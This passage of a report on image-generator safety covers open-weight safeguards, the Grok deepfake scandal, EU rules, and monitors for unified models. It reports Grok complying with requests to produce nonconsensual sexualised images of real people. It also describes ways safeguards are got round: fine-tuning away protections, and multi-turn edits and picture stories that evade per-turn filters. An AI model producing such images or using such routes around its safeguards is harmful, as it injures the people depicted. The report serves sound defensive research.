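People may also have no chance to object to changes that have nothing to do with safety. In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with hair without being asked, and the services offered no way to keep it. Neither a count of refusals nor a nudity filter would detect any of these 22 cases.

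## What protection remains when a model is released or deployed without its filters?

If the woman with the birthday card downloaded an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained weights, she could make the card on her own laptop. Input filters and output classifiers are separate programs, so she could choose whether to run them. If she ran neither, no filter would wrongly flag the cake knife as a weapon, but none would block a harmful request either. There would also be no account monitoring, because the developer would never see her requests.

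*OPSD-Erase* (2026), which presents a concept-erasure method, calls safety inside the weights "a core requirement" for open models. It cites a count of 6.5 million images posted on the model-sharing site Civitai between October 2023 and April 2024. Over that period, the share rated above PG-13 rose from 55% to 73%. Images rated above PG-13 include plenty of lawful adult material, so the count is better evidence of demand for what filters usually block than of harm.

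The protections from filtered training data and changes to the weights remain in a downloaded copy, at least until someone modifies it. The licence that comes with the weights can also forbid misuse, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can identify.

### What Black Forest Labs does before release

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the safeguards for five open-weight FLUX.2 models, which generate and edit images. The company removed several kinds of nude and pornographic images from the training data. It also removed known child sexual abuse material, working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection charity it joined in March 2025 (IWF, 2025). It then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress abusive sexual images, whether a user asks for them in text or uploads a photograph to alter. It supplies filters with the weights,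 and after release it asks websites that misuse the models to take them down.

Before Black Forest Labs released its FLUX.2 models, an outside firm, Cinder, tested them with direct and disguised requests for child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images. Cinder ran about 3,800 prompts on the FLUX.2 models and on rival open models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and people labelled the results. Black Forest Labs reports that fine-tuning cut "vulnerabilities" by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, and that its released models had less than a tenth as many as other popular open models.

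These figures are relative. The company's chart compares each model with the worst one tested, Hunyuan Image 3.0, but omits how often that model failed. The remaining failure rate depends heavily on the starting rate. If an early version had, hypothetically, produced a forbidden image for half of the prompts, a 77% cut would leave 11.5% and a 98% cut would leave 1%. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one forbidden image would be about 70% after the 77% cut and 10% after the 98% cut. Someone running the model on a private computer can make unlimited attempts.

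Black Forest Labs commissioned the test, and its announcement doesn't report how often the fine-tuning spoils acceptable requests. The company says standard moderation can nearly eliminate the remaining failures, but a private user can leave it out.

Three of the five models have a non-commercial licence, and the company says the licences for its most capable open models prohibit unlawful use and require filters. The two smallest, with 4 billion parameters, have the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people generate with the model. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b*, the documentation for one of them, tells users to add their own filtering, monitoring and access controls. These two models belong to the group that the company expects people to run most on their own computers, and that group had the fewest vulnerabilities in Cinder's test.

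### Do the built-in protections survive fine-tuning?

People fine-tune open models for ordinary reasons, such as drawing a particular product or imitating a house style. Friedrich and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning undid much of the benefit of filtered data. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) raises the same concern about concept erasure, because later fine-tuning can reshape the internal representations that erasure changed.

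Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its evaluation could not directly measure resistance to deliberate modification, but it expects that overcoming its safeguards would take more expertise, data and computing power than overcoming those of other models. That expectation is more plausible for concepts that filtering kept out of the training data than for those that fine-tuning only suppressed. The company also relies on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai to remove modified versions made for abuse. Removal limits their spread but doesn't affect private copies.

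### What happened with Grok

The operator of a hosted service keeps the weights and can change every filter around them at any time. xAI had this control when Grok's image tools caused an international scandal.

In 2025, xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Fortune (2026) reported that in late December 2025, the Grok account on X apparently began granting many requests to alter pictures that other people had posted. In early January, it still accepted requests to put women in transparent bikinis.

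AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 of the Grok account's images from the last week of December. People in minimal clothing, mostly women, appeared in 53% of them, and Google's Gemini classified 2% as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a campaign group's figure of 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images.

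Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) reported that X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of the account's images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. But Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images than the account on X.

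Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot themselves. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that it complied even after they warned that the people shown were vulnerable or would be humiliated. xAI replied to Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies". Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that, in Reuters' tests, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

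In June 2026, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* reported on publicly viewable images and videos that people had made with Grok Imagine. They showed celebrities and at least one politician held captive, women performing sex acts, and full nudity. WIRED looked at what Grok had produced and hosted, so its findings don't show how often the system refused similar requests.

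### A permissive policy, a missing rule or a failed classifier?

Spicy mode was a policy choice that can explain nude pictures of invented adults. Undressing a real person in a photograph is a separate matter, and Grok's rule on it seems to have been missing or incomplete. In Reuters' tests, the reporters told Grok that there was no consent, so it did not have to infer this. Three other companies' systems refused, which also suggests that a workable rule was technically possible.

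A test by The Verge points to a gap in the rule xAI later adopted. ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026) reports that Grok had stopped removing clothes from women in some cases, but it undressed a male reporter in photographs he uploaded of himself. The rule was most likely written only with women in mind, although a classifier trained mostly on pictures of women could produce the same result.

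The differences between the account on X and Grok's own app suggest that xAI changed the software or access rules around one product without making the underlying model much safer. The fall from about half of images to under a tenth within two weeks also shows that an operator can act quickly once it decides to.

To establish that a classifier failed, we would need internal records showing that it had checked an image and passed it, and xAI has not published any. A widely quoted apology that cited "a failure in safeguards" is not evidence of the cause, because Grok wrote it at a user's request and xAI did not post it (Ars Technica, *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids*, 2026).

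Vergnolle concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. One piece of evidence is a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. This is stronger evidence of underinvestment than of deliberate removal. The European Commission opened an investigation in January and has not yet reached a conclusion.

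### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) added the ban to the AI Act. For adults, the ban covers realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent.

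Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. A provider breaks the ban if it intends the system to make such images. It also breaks the ban if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer, meaning a business or professional that uses the system, breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such images.

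The Regulation's explanatory text lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters and abuse detection. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The Regulation sets no maximum failure rate, so a developer can't tell from a test score whether its system complies.

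The original developer of an open-weight model would not be responsible for what a modified copy generates if the change counts as a "significant technical modification", but the Regulation doesn't specify whether a short fine-tuning run on a home computer would count. When someone gets round the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, and the explanatory text lists open-source release as a factor in deciding what is reasonable. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

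The ban would probably not have covered many of the pictures that started the Grok scandal. It excludes partly nude images of adults in which no intimate parts are visible, so it doesn't cover an ordinary bikini edit, though it might cover one with a transparent bikini. It also permits edits that don't increase exposure, such as brightening an existing intimate picture. Gemini and GPT blocked some such edits in Yang and colleagues' test, so a company that copied their strictness would go further than the ban requires.

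Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). National authorities are the main enforcers (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), but the Regulation gives the Commission enforcement power over AI built into a very large platform such as X.

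### Rules for services and users

The EU's Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports and, in one of them, classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The law depends heavily on self-assessments, so a platform that leaves a product out can avoid scrutiny until something goes wrong.

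The UK's Online Safety Act also regulates services, but it doesn't fully cover standalone image generators. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web. Ofcom could investigate X, where users share the images. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by 14 October it had narrowed the case to illegal content and reached no findings.

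The table shows who has the duty under each rule. The last row comes from *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), which notes that the EU has set no fixed deadline for removal.

| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban under the AI Act | Provider; deployers only for deliberate use | Adequate safeguards against the banned images |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess and reduce risks |
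| UK Online Safety Act | Services where users share content, and search services | Limit exposure to illegal content and remove it quickly |
| UK offence, from 6 February 2026 | Anyone who creates or requests an intimate image without consent | Not to do so |
| US and UK removal rules | Platforms | Remove AI-generated intimate images made without consent within 48 hours |

Of these, only the EU ban requires the developer of a general image generator to build in safeguards before anyone complains. The British offence for models adapted to make child abuse images also applies to developers, but it covers a much narrower group of models.

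### Should developers release the weights?

Black Forest Labs argues that open models support research and competition and let small companies build tools they could not otherwise afford to develop. It also says it is the only European or American lab releasing leading open-weight models for image generation, and argues that if it stopped, people would still have the rival models that did worse in Cinder's test. The studies of erasure, preference training and steering also support the case for openness, because researchers needed access to the weights of models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 to carry them out.

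The comparative argument implies that if someone determined to misuse image models can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, careful safeguards in FLUX.2 prevent little of that person's abuse. They do more to stop casual misuse and to protect businesses that build on the model in good faith.

The case for restriction starts from the fact that a developer cannot withdraw every copy of a released model, which Black Forest Labs concedes. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* calls for a ban on AI that can be used to create sexual deepfakes, and also raises concerns about general-purpose face-swapping software. A ban that broad could also cover most capable image editors, regardless of their safeguards.

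Shultz and colleagues want the EU rules to cover misuse of open-weight models, and they also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have a duty to check whom they serve. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For another 22, the team found pages with a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's name, biography or portrait. Models already in circulation will keep working even if developers release no more weights, and much of this harm happens on small sites, often based abroad, so the duties on hosts and payment companies would be a useful addition.

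## What would safety alignment of the whole system require?

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of his neighbour and revises it over four turns. He asks the system to remove the background, put the neighbour on courthouse steps, add a police officer on each side, and add a television news banner with the neighbour's name. Each instruction is ordinary on its own, but the finished picture is a false news report of a real person's arrest, which most image policies would forbid as forgery.

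Refusal training, an output classifier and an input filter that checks one turn at a time could each miss this edit. The findings so far suggest six requirements for a system that would catch it, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Requirement | Tested | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or restore the backbone's refusals | For text replies | Restoring refusals of harmful image requests |
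| Apply one policy to the outcome | Measuring how far systems fall short | A system that applies one policy across all tasks |
| Judge inputs, earlier turns and output together | Prompt histories, with or without a first image; sets of finished pictures | All of these at once |
| Use the model's understanding to plan, inspect and correct its images | Planning in text; labelling its own unsafe images for retraining | Rewarding itself for safety |
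| Set refusals and filters jointly | Switching refusals on and off in front of fixed filters | Tuning both together |
| Test the bare model and the full system | One open model against its hosted version | Doing so after every update |

### Keep or restore the backbone's refusals

A unified model should refuse at least the requests that its language backbone refused, whether the reply would be text or a picture. Developers can preserve these refusals by including safety examples in the training that adds image generation, as Chameleon's developers did, or restore them afterwards.

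*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) takes the second route for text models that lost refusals when developers fine-tuned them for a specialist field. The method takes the refusal direction from the original model and writes it into the weight matrices of the fine-tuned one. This repair is permanent and needs no training, whereas steering methods such as MARS have to adjust activations whenever the model runs. A unified model would be harder to repair this way, because adding image generation can change far more of the network than specialist fine-tuning does, so the original direction may no longer lead to a refusal.

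Repairs also have to work when a request includes a picture. *MMAligner* (2026) found that four open models' refusal rates for unsafe requests fell by about 32 percentage points, on average, when the requests combined text and images. Qwen2.5-VL's rate fell from about 80% to below 50%. Further checks ruled out the explanation that the models had failed to recognise the harmful intent. The paper proposes recalibrating the models' internal representations. D'Incà and colleagues found that their refusal direction, derived from text, raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate for harmful video requests by 59.4 points.

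All of these models reply only in text. In a unified model, training also has to make a refusal more likely than the token that starts an image, and Peng and colleagues noticed that Tar occasionally produced image tokens even on text-only tasks. Aerni and colleagues trained Janus-Pro to refuse instead of starting an image, but only for pictures of feet.

The main objection is that even a perfect repair would restore only the safety the backbone had. BLIP3-o, which keeps its backbone unchanged, still drew most of the harmful pictures in UniSAFE. In the neighbour's case, restored refusals would help if the man openly asked for a fake arrest, but would do little if he asked to add two police officers.

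### Apply one policy to the outcome

The system should make the same decision about a harmful picture whichever task the user chooses to produce it. UniSAFE can test this because Lee and colleagues used the same targets for all four image tasks.

The published averages make GPT-5 look fairly consistent, with attack success rates between 26.4% and 34.8% across the four tasks. But the averages don't show whether the same pictures got through each time. With $a_t$ as the success rate for task $t$, and independent failures, the chance that at least one of the four versions succeeds is

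$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{4}(1-a_t)\approx 77\%.$$

If GPT-5 always failed on the same targets, the figure would be only about 35%. A developer could check whether it does by counting the targets that the system stops in all four forms. This count would measure the consistency of a policy better than four separate averages.

A model's behavior can also depart from its company's written policy. Yang and colleagues compared three companies' rules and found that OpenAI's explicitly covered political content, while Google's did not address it. Yet GPT allowed 70.4% of edits to unsafe political images, compared with 34.8% for Gemini.

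A single classifier could apply the same written policy to the pictures from every task. SafeGuard-VL, from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, is designed to follow a written policy. Yang and colleagues suggest combining such a classifier with rules about intent, so that a user could blur a violent image but not make it more prominent. They have not built or tested this combination.

However, the same picture can result from very different acts. Generating a bloody battle scene creates a new violent image, while brightening a real war photograph does not. A picture of an invented man's arrest may be an illustration for a crime novel. A policy on outcomes therefore has to cover where the picture came from and what the system changed. In the example, the final turn should get the same answer as a single request for a news picture of the neighbour under arrest, so the system has to keep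 a record that the man in the picture came from an uploaded photograph.

### Judge inputs, earlier turns and output together

A filter that checks one turn at a time bases its decision on the latest prompt $x_t$, and perhaps the latest picture $y_t$. A filter for the whole conversation would use everything up to that point:

$$D_t=f(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots,x_t,y_t).$$

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of this idea in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*. They studied picture stories of two to five panels in which each panel looks ordinary but the sequence conveys hatred of a group. A historical example is a pair of drawings from a Nazi children's book. The first shows a prosperous couple with a thin Jewish lawyer, and the second shows the couple poor and the lawyer fat and rich.

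The team adapted 55 stories into two languages and three visual styles and ran each version three times on five commercial generators. Checks on individual turns had almost no effect, and the generators failed to complete only 2.2% to 6.2% of the stories. People judged between 80.4% and 99.0% of the completed stories hateful.

To test detectors, Leng and colleagues collected 969 hateful picture stories and 990 harmless ones. They made each harmless story by changing as little as possible in a hateful one, so that a detector couldn't tell the two apart by subject or setting.

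| Detector | What it receives | Hateful stories caught | Harmless stories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | All finished pictures | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Q16 | All finished pictures, joined into one | 34.9% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | All finished pictures | 67.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a monitor | All prompts so far | 97.3% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a monitor | The user's first picture and all prompts so far | 92.6% | 0.0% |

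The last three rows use the same model, so the improvement did not come from a more capable classifier. The prompts spell out details that a viewer would have to infer from the pictures. The monitor also runs before each picture is made, so it can end the session before the story is complete. When only the pictures were available, having a model describe them before judging them raised the share caught to 80.2%. A small detector trained on 200 hateful and 200 harmless sets caught 78.9%.

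The prompt-only result rests on 110 hateful and 110 harmless sequences. The monitor wrongly flagged two of the harmless ones, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 0.2% to 6.4%. All the sequences come from the same 55 stories, most of which concern racial or religious hatred. It is unknown how well the monitor would detect a false arrest.

False alarms are the most serious objection. If one session in a thousand were hateful and the monitor flagged 1.8% of the others, only about 5% of the sessions it stopped would be hateful. Ordinary sessions should trigger it less often than Leng and colleagues' controls, which were deliberately similar to hateful sessions, but the team did not test everyday use. A longer history also creates more opportunities for error, since a remark in the first turn can make a harmless later request look suspicious.

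For the neighbour's picture, the monitor would have the upload, the courthouse and the police officers as context when the man asks for the news banner. It might reasonably allow the third turn, because people make joke pictures of their friends. But the banner makes the scene look like a news report, so the monitor could stop the session before the system draws it.

### Use the model's understanding to plan, inspect and correct its images

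A unified model can describe a picture before drawing it and examine the result afterwards. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (2026) reports that planning in text consistently lowered the rate of unsafe images, though the protection was fragile. In the neighbour's case, a plan for the last turn might read "a news broadcast reporting this man's arrest", which is easier to compare with a policy than "add a banner".

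A model can also turn its inspection into a training signal. *GvU*, the method from *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, has the model draw a picture from a prompt and then measures how well the model could recover the prompt from the picture. Let $I$ be the picture and $T_1,\dots,T_L$ the tokens of the prompt. The reward is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the true tokens:

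$$R(T,I)=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{L}p_\theta(T_j\mid I,T_1,\dots,T_{j-1})\right)^{1/L}.$$

Suppose the prompt is "three red balls" and each word is one token. If the picture shows three red balls, the model might give the words probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.87. If it shows only two, the probability of "three" might drop to 0.1, and the reward would fall to 0.43. The $1/L$ stops long prompts from scoring lower just because they have more tokens.

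For each prompt, the model draws a group of $G$ pictures, and the program compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training makes the model more likely to draw pictures with a positive $A_i$ and less likely to draw those with a negative one. Limits on each update and a penalty for moving too far from a frozen copy of the model keep training stable. Training uses 50,000 written prompts and needs no outside judge or image collection.

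The researchers applied this to X-Omni, a hybrid built on Qwen2.5. Its GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.81, with clear gains in counting and placing objects correctly. Its score on DPG-Bench, which uses long, detailed prompts, rose from 84.1 to 85.7.

*UniCorn*, a method from Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), gives one model three roles. As the proposer, BAGEL wrote 5,000 prompts. As the solver, it drew eight pictures for each. As the judge, it explained its assessment of every picture and gave it a score from 0 to 10. The team then turned these records into three kinds of training example, alongside the best pictures and their prompts:

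- **Caption:** given the best picture, recover the prompt.
- **Judgement:** given a prompt and a picture, predict the assessment.
- **Reflection:** given a poor picture and its assessment, produce the better one.

Training took about seven hours on eight GPUs. It raised BAGEL's scores by 4 points on GenEval, 5 on WISE and 6.5 on OneIG, three tests of image generation.

Neither study's benchmarks measure safety, so these results are no evidence that self-reward makes a model's pictures safer. GvU's reward could even make them less safe. For a harmful prompt, the picture that best matches the prompt is usually the most harmful one, and that picture earns the highest reward. A safety version would need a second term, for example

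$$R_{\text{safe}}=R(T,I)-\lambda\,u(T,I),$$

where $u$ is the model's own estimate of the probability that the picture breaks the policy, and $\lambda$ sets how much safety counts.

In an invented example, a harmful picture scores 0.87 for matching its prompt and a harmless alternative scores 0.43. If $\lambda=1$ and the model estimates $u$ at 0.9 and 0.05 respectively, the totals are −0.03 and 0.38, so training favours the harmless picture. If the model fails to recognise the harm and estimates 0.1 instead of 0.9, the harmful picture's total is 0.77 and training reinforces it. Self-reward therefore depends on how well the model recognises unsafe images.

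### Safety training built for unified models

*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks*, from June 2026, uses a unified model's own judgement for safety. The model labels the unsafe pictures that guide changes to its codebook. In the larger, 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, this lowered the share of images flagged for violence from 32% to 18%, and for illegal activity from 32% to 15%. The share flagged for violence also fell from 34% to 16% in VILA-U and from 38% to 22% in Emu3. The method had little effect on ordinary pictures, whose TIFA score fell from 79.3 to 78.9.

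This is the only safety-training method among these studies designed for image generation by unified models. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) and Han and Lee also use safety rewards, but for text-to-image diffusion models, which cannot assess their own pictures. *SafeEditor* uses a unified model to correct unsafe pictures from other generators. A unified model might learn to correct its own unsafe pictures from examples like UniCorn's reflection examples, with an unsafe picture replacing the poor one, but Han and colleagues did not try this.

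The codebook method is also limited, because it removes harmful visual patterns and the fake arrest image contains none. A generator should be able to draw courthouses, police officers and news banners.

### Can the model recognise its own unsafe pictures?

The evidence on this conflicts. Most of the stronger models in UniSAFE scored only about 60% on self-awareness, while the model in the codebook study agreed with people on 78% to 91% of pictures. It also caught 81% to 90% of the harmful ones and was more accurate than the dedicated detectors in all four categories tested.

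The difference probably comes from the material tested. The codebook study asked about sexual content, violence, self-harm and shocking images, most of which are visible in the picture. UniSAFE's requests combine harmless-looking parts, and its reported figure covers harmful text as well as pictures. A model may therefore be useful for detecting gore but poor at detecting a faked picture of an arrest.

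Studies also differ on whether models are better at understanding pictures or at drawing them. Han and colleagues designed UniCorn for models that recognise a mistake in a picture but cannot avoid making it. Aerni and colleagues found models that could draw things they could not describe. Self-inspection should work well for the first kind of model, but for the second it would fail on the pictures the model had learned to draw without understanding them.

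These weaknesses are a reason to have an independent monitor make the final decision. If a generator can't detect that a symbol is hateful, it may draw the symbol and then approve the picture. Self-reward adds a risk when the generator and the judge share weights, because each update to the generator can also change the judge. A separate monitor stays fixed while the generator trains. Leng and colleagues chose a separate monitor for a more practical reason. An image generator prompted for a yes-or-no answer may draw or edit a picture instead.

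An independent monitor has the usual limits of an outside filter. For example, it requires extra computation and doesn't protect downloaded weights. A developer could use self-inspection to reduce the number of unsafe pictures and still have a separate model decide which ones to show. None of these studies compares that combination with either part alone.

### Set refusals and filters jointly

Because false alarms accumulate across layers, developers should tune refusals and filters together. Let $r$ be the strength of the model's refusals and $\tau$ the filter's threshold. Joint tuning means choosing both to minimise unsafe output $U$ while keeping over-refusal $O$ below a limit $b$:

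$$\min_{r,\tau}\; U(r,\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad O(r,\tau)\le b.$$

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, with and without the chat model's refusals, cover only two of the possible combinations.

Measured over-refusal depends on which acceptable requests are tested. Yang and colleagues sent the same harmless editing instructions with two sets of safe images. One set covered sensitive subjects, such as permitted pictures related to violence, and the other consisted of 200 everyday photographs. Gemini blocked 10.9% of the edits to the first set and 3.6% of those to the second, while GPT blocked 7.0% and 0.7%. (The paper's comparison gives 14.0% and 11.5% for the two models on the first set, but those averages include edits to unsafe images.) A developer who tuned GPT only on everyday photographs would see almost no over-refusal and could make the system stricter, which would block more legitimate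 requests from users such as nurses and history teachers.

Training examples need the same balance. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) notes that a model trained on another system's replies also picks up that system's pattern of refusals. The paper proposes training the model on its own replies, produced under guidance, to make it safer without teaching it unnecessary refusals or losing useful behavior. The method is for models that read images and reply in text, and nobody appears to have adapted it to image generation.

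The strongest objection is that tests cannot determine how much weight to give each kind of error. In the outside testers' conversations, adding refusals to GPT-4o reduced unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and increased over-refusal by 8.5 points. If the same rates held for a service where 1% of requests were harmful, the change would be worthwhile only if showing a harmful image were more than about 530 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one. At the rates for the real-world prompts, where both changed by 0.3 points, it would have to be more than 99 times as bad.

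For the four-turn edit, the developer would also need an acceptable example that closely resembles it. A drama student might upload her own photograph and make the same edits for a poster, with the title of the play in place of the news banner. The developer would need a setting that stops the original edit but allows the student's.

### Test the bare model and the full system after each update

Filters can hide a weak generator, so developers need to test the model both with and without them. Yang and colleagues could make this comparison for Alibaba's Qwen image editor, because the company publishes the weights of the model behind its paid service.

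| System | Edits to safe images blocked | Edits to unsafe images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model running locally | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Alibaba's hosted service | 1.7% | 11.8% |

The local model never refused, even when the instruction was harmful. All the protection came from the hosted service, which returned only error codes. Yang and colleagues' results fit image filtering better than the text filtering they suggest. The service blocked 12.0% of neutral edits to unsafe images but only 2.1% of harmful edits to safe ones. It also blocked 61.9% of edits to unsafe sexual images, and these blocks made up nearly half of all its blocks on unsafe images. A nudity detector could explain much of this pattern.

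Updates can make a system less safe even when no safeguard changes. Leng and colleagues found that people judged 80.4% of the stories from Gemini 2.5's image model hateful, compared with 98.6% for Gemini 3.1's. Between GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2, the share rose from 82.9% to 99.0%. In English, the old and new versions were almost equal, at 97% to 99%. Nearly all of the increase came from Chinese, because the older models often wrote meaningless characters in signs and speech bubbles, which accidentally removed the hateful message, and the newer models write Chinese better.

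The fake arrest also depends on legible writing. A generator that garbled the neighbour's name would pass a safety test on this edit by accident, and the next version might fail it. Developers should therefore record why each test produced a safe result, and distinguish a refusal or a block from a picture the model couldn't draw.

Cost is a weak reason not to repeat such tests. Yang and colleagues' 5,940 requests took between 10 and 29 hours per system and cost about $560 for all four, although the test recorded only whether each system returned a picture, and having people judge the pictures would cost more. Access is a greater difficulty. Outside researchers can test the bare version of an open model, but for Gemini and GPT they can test only the complete system, and the companies can change its filters at any time. Developers can test both versions privately, but if they tune a system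 to the same fixed set of requests after every update, good results on that set will become a less and less reliable guide to how the system handles other requests. Regular testing would need some new requests each time, along with a few old ones to make the versions comparable.
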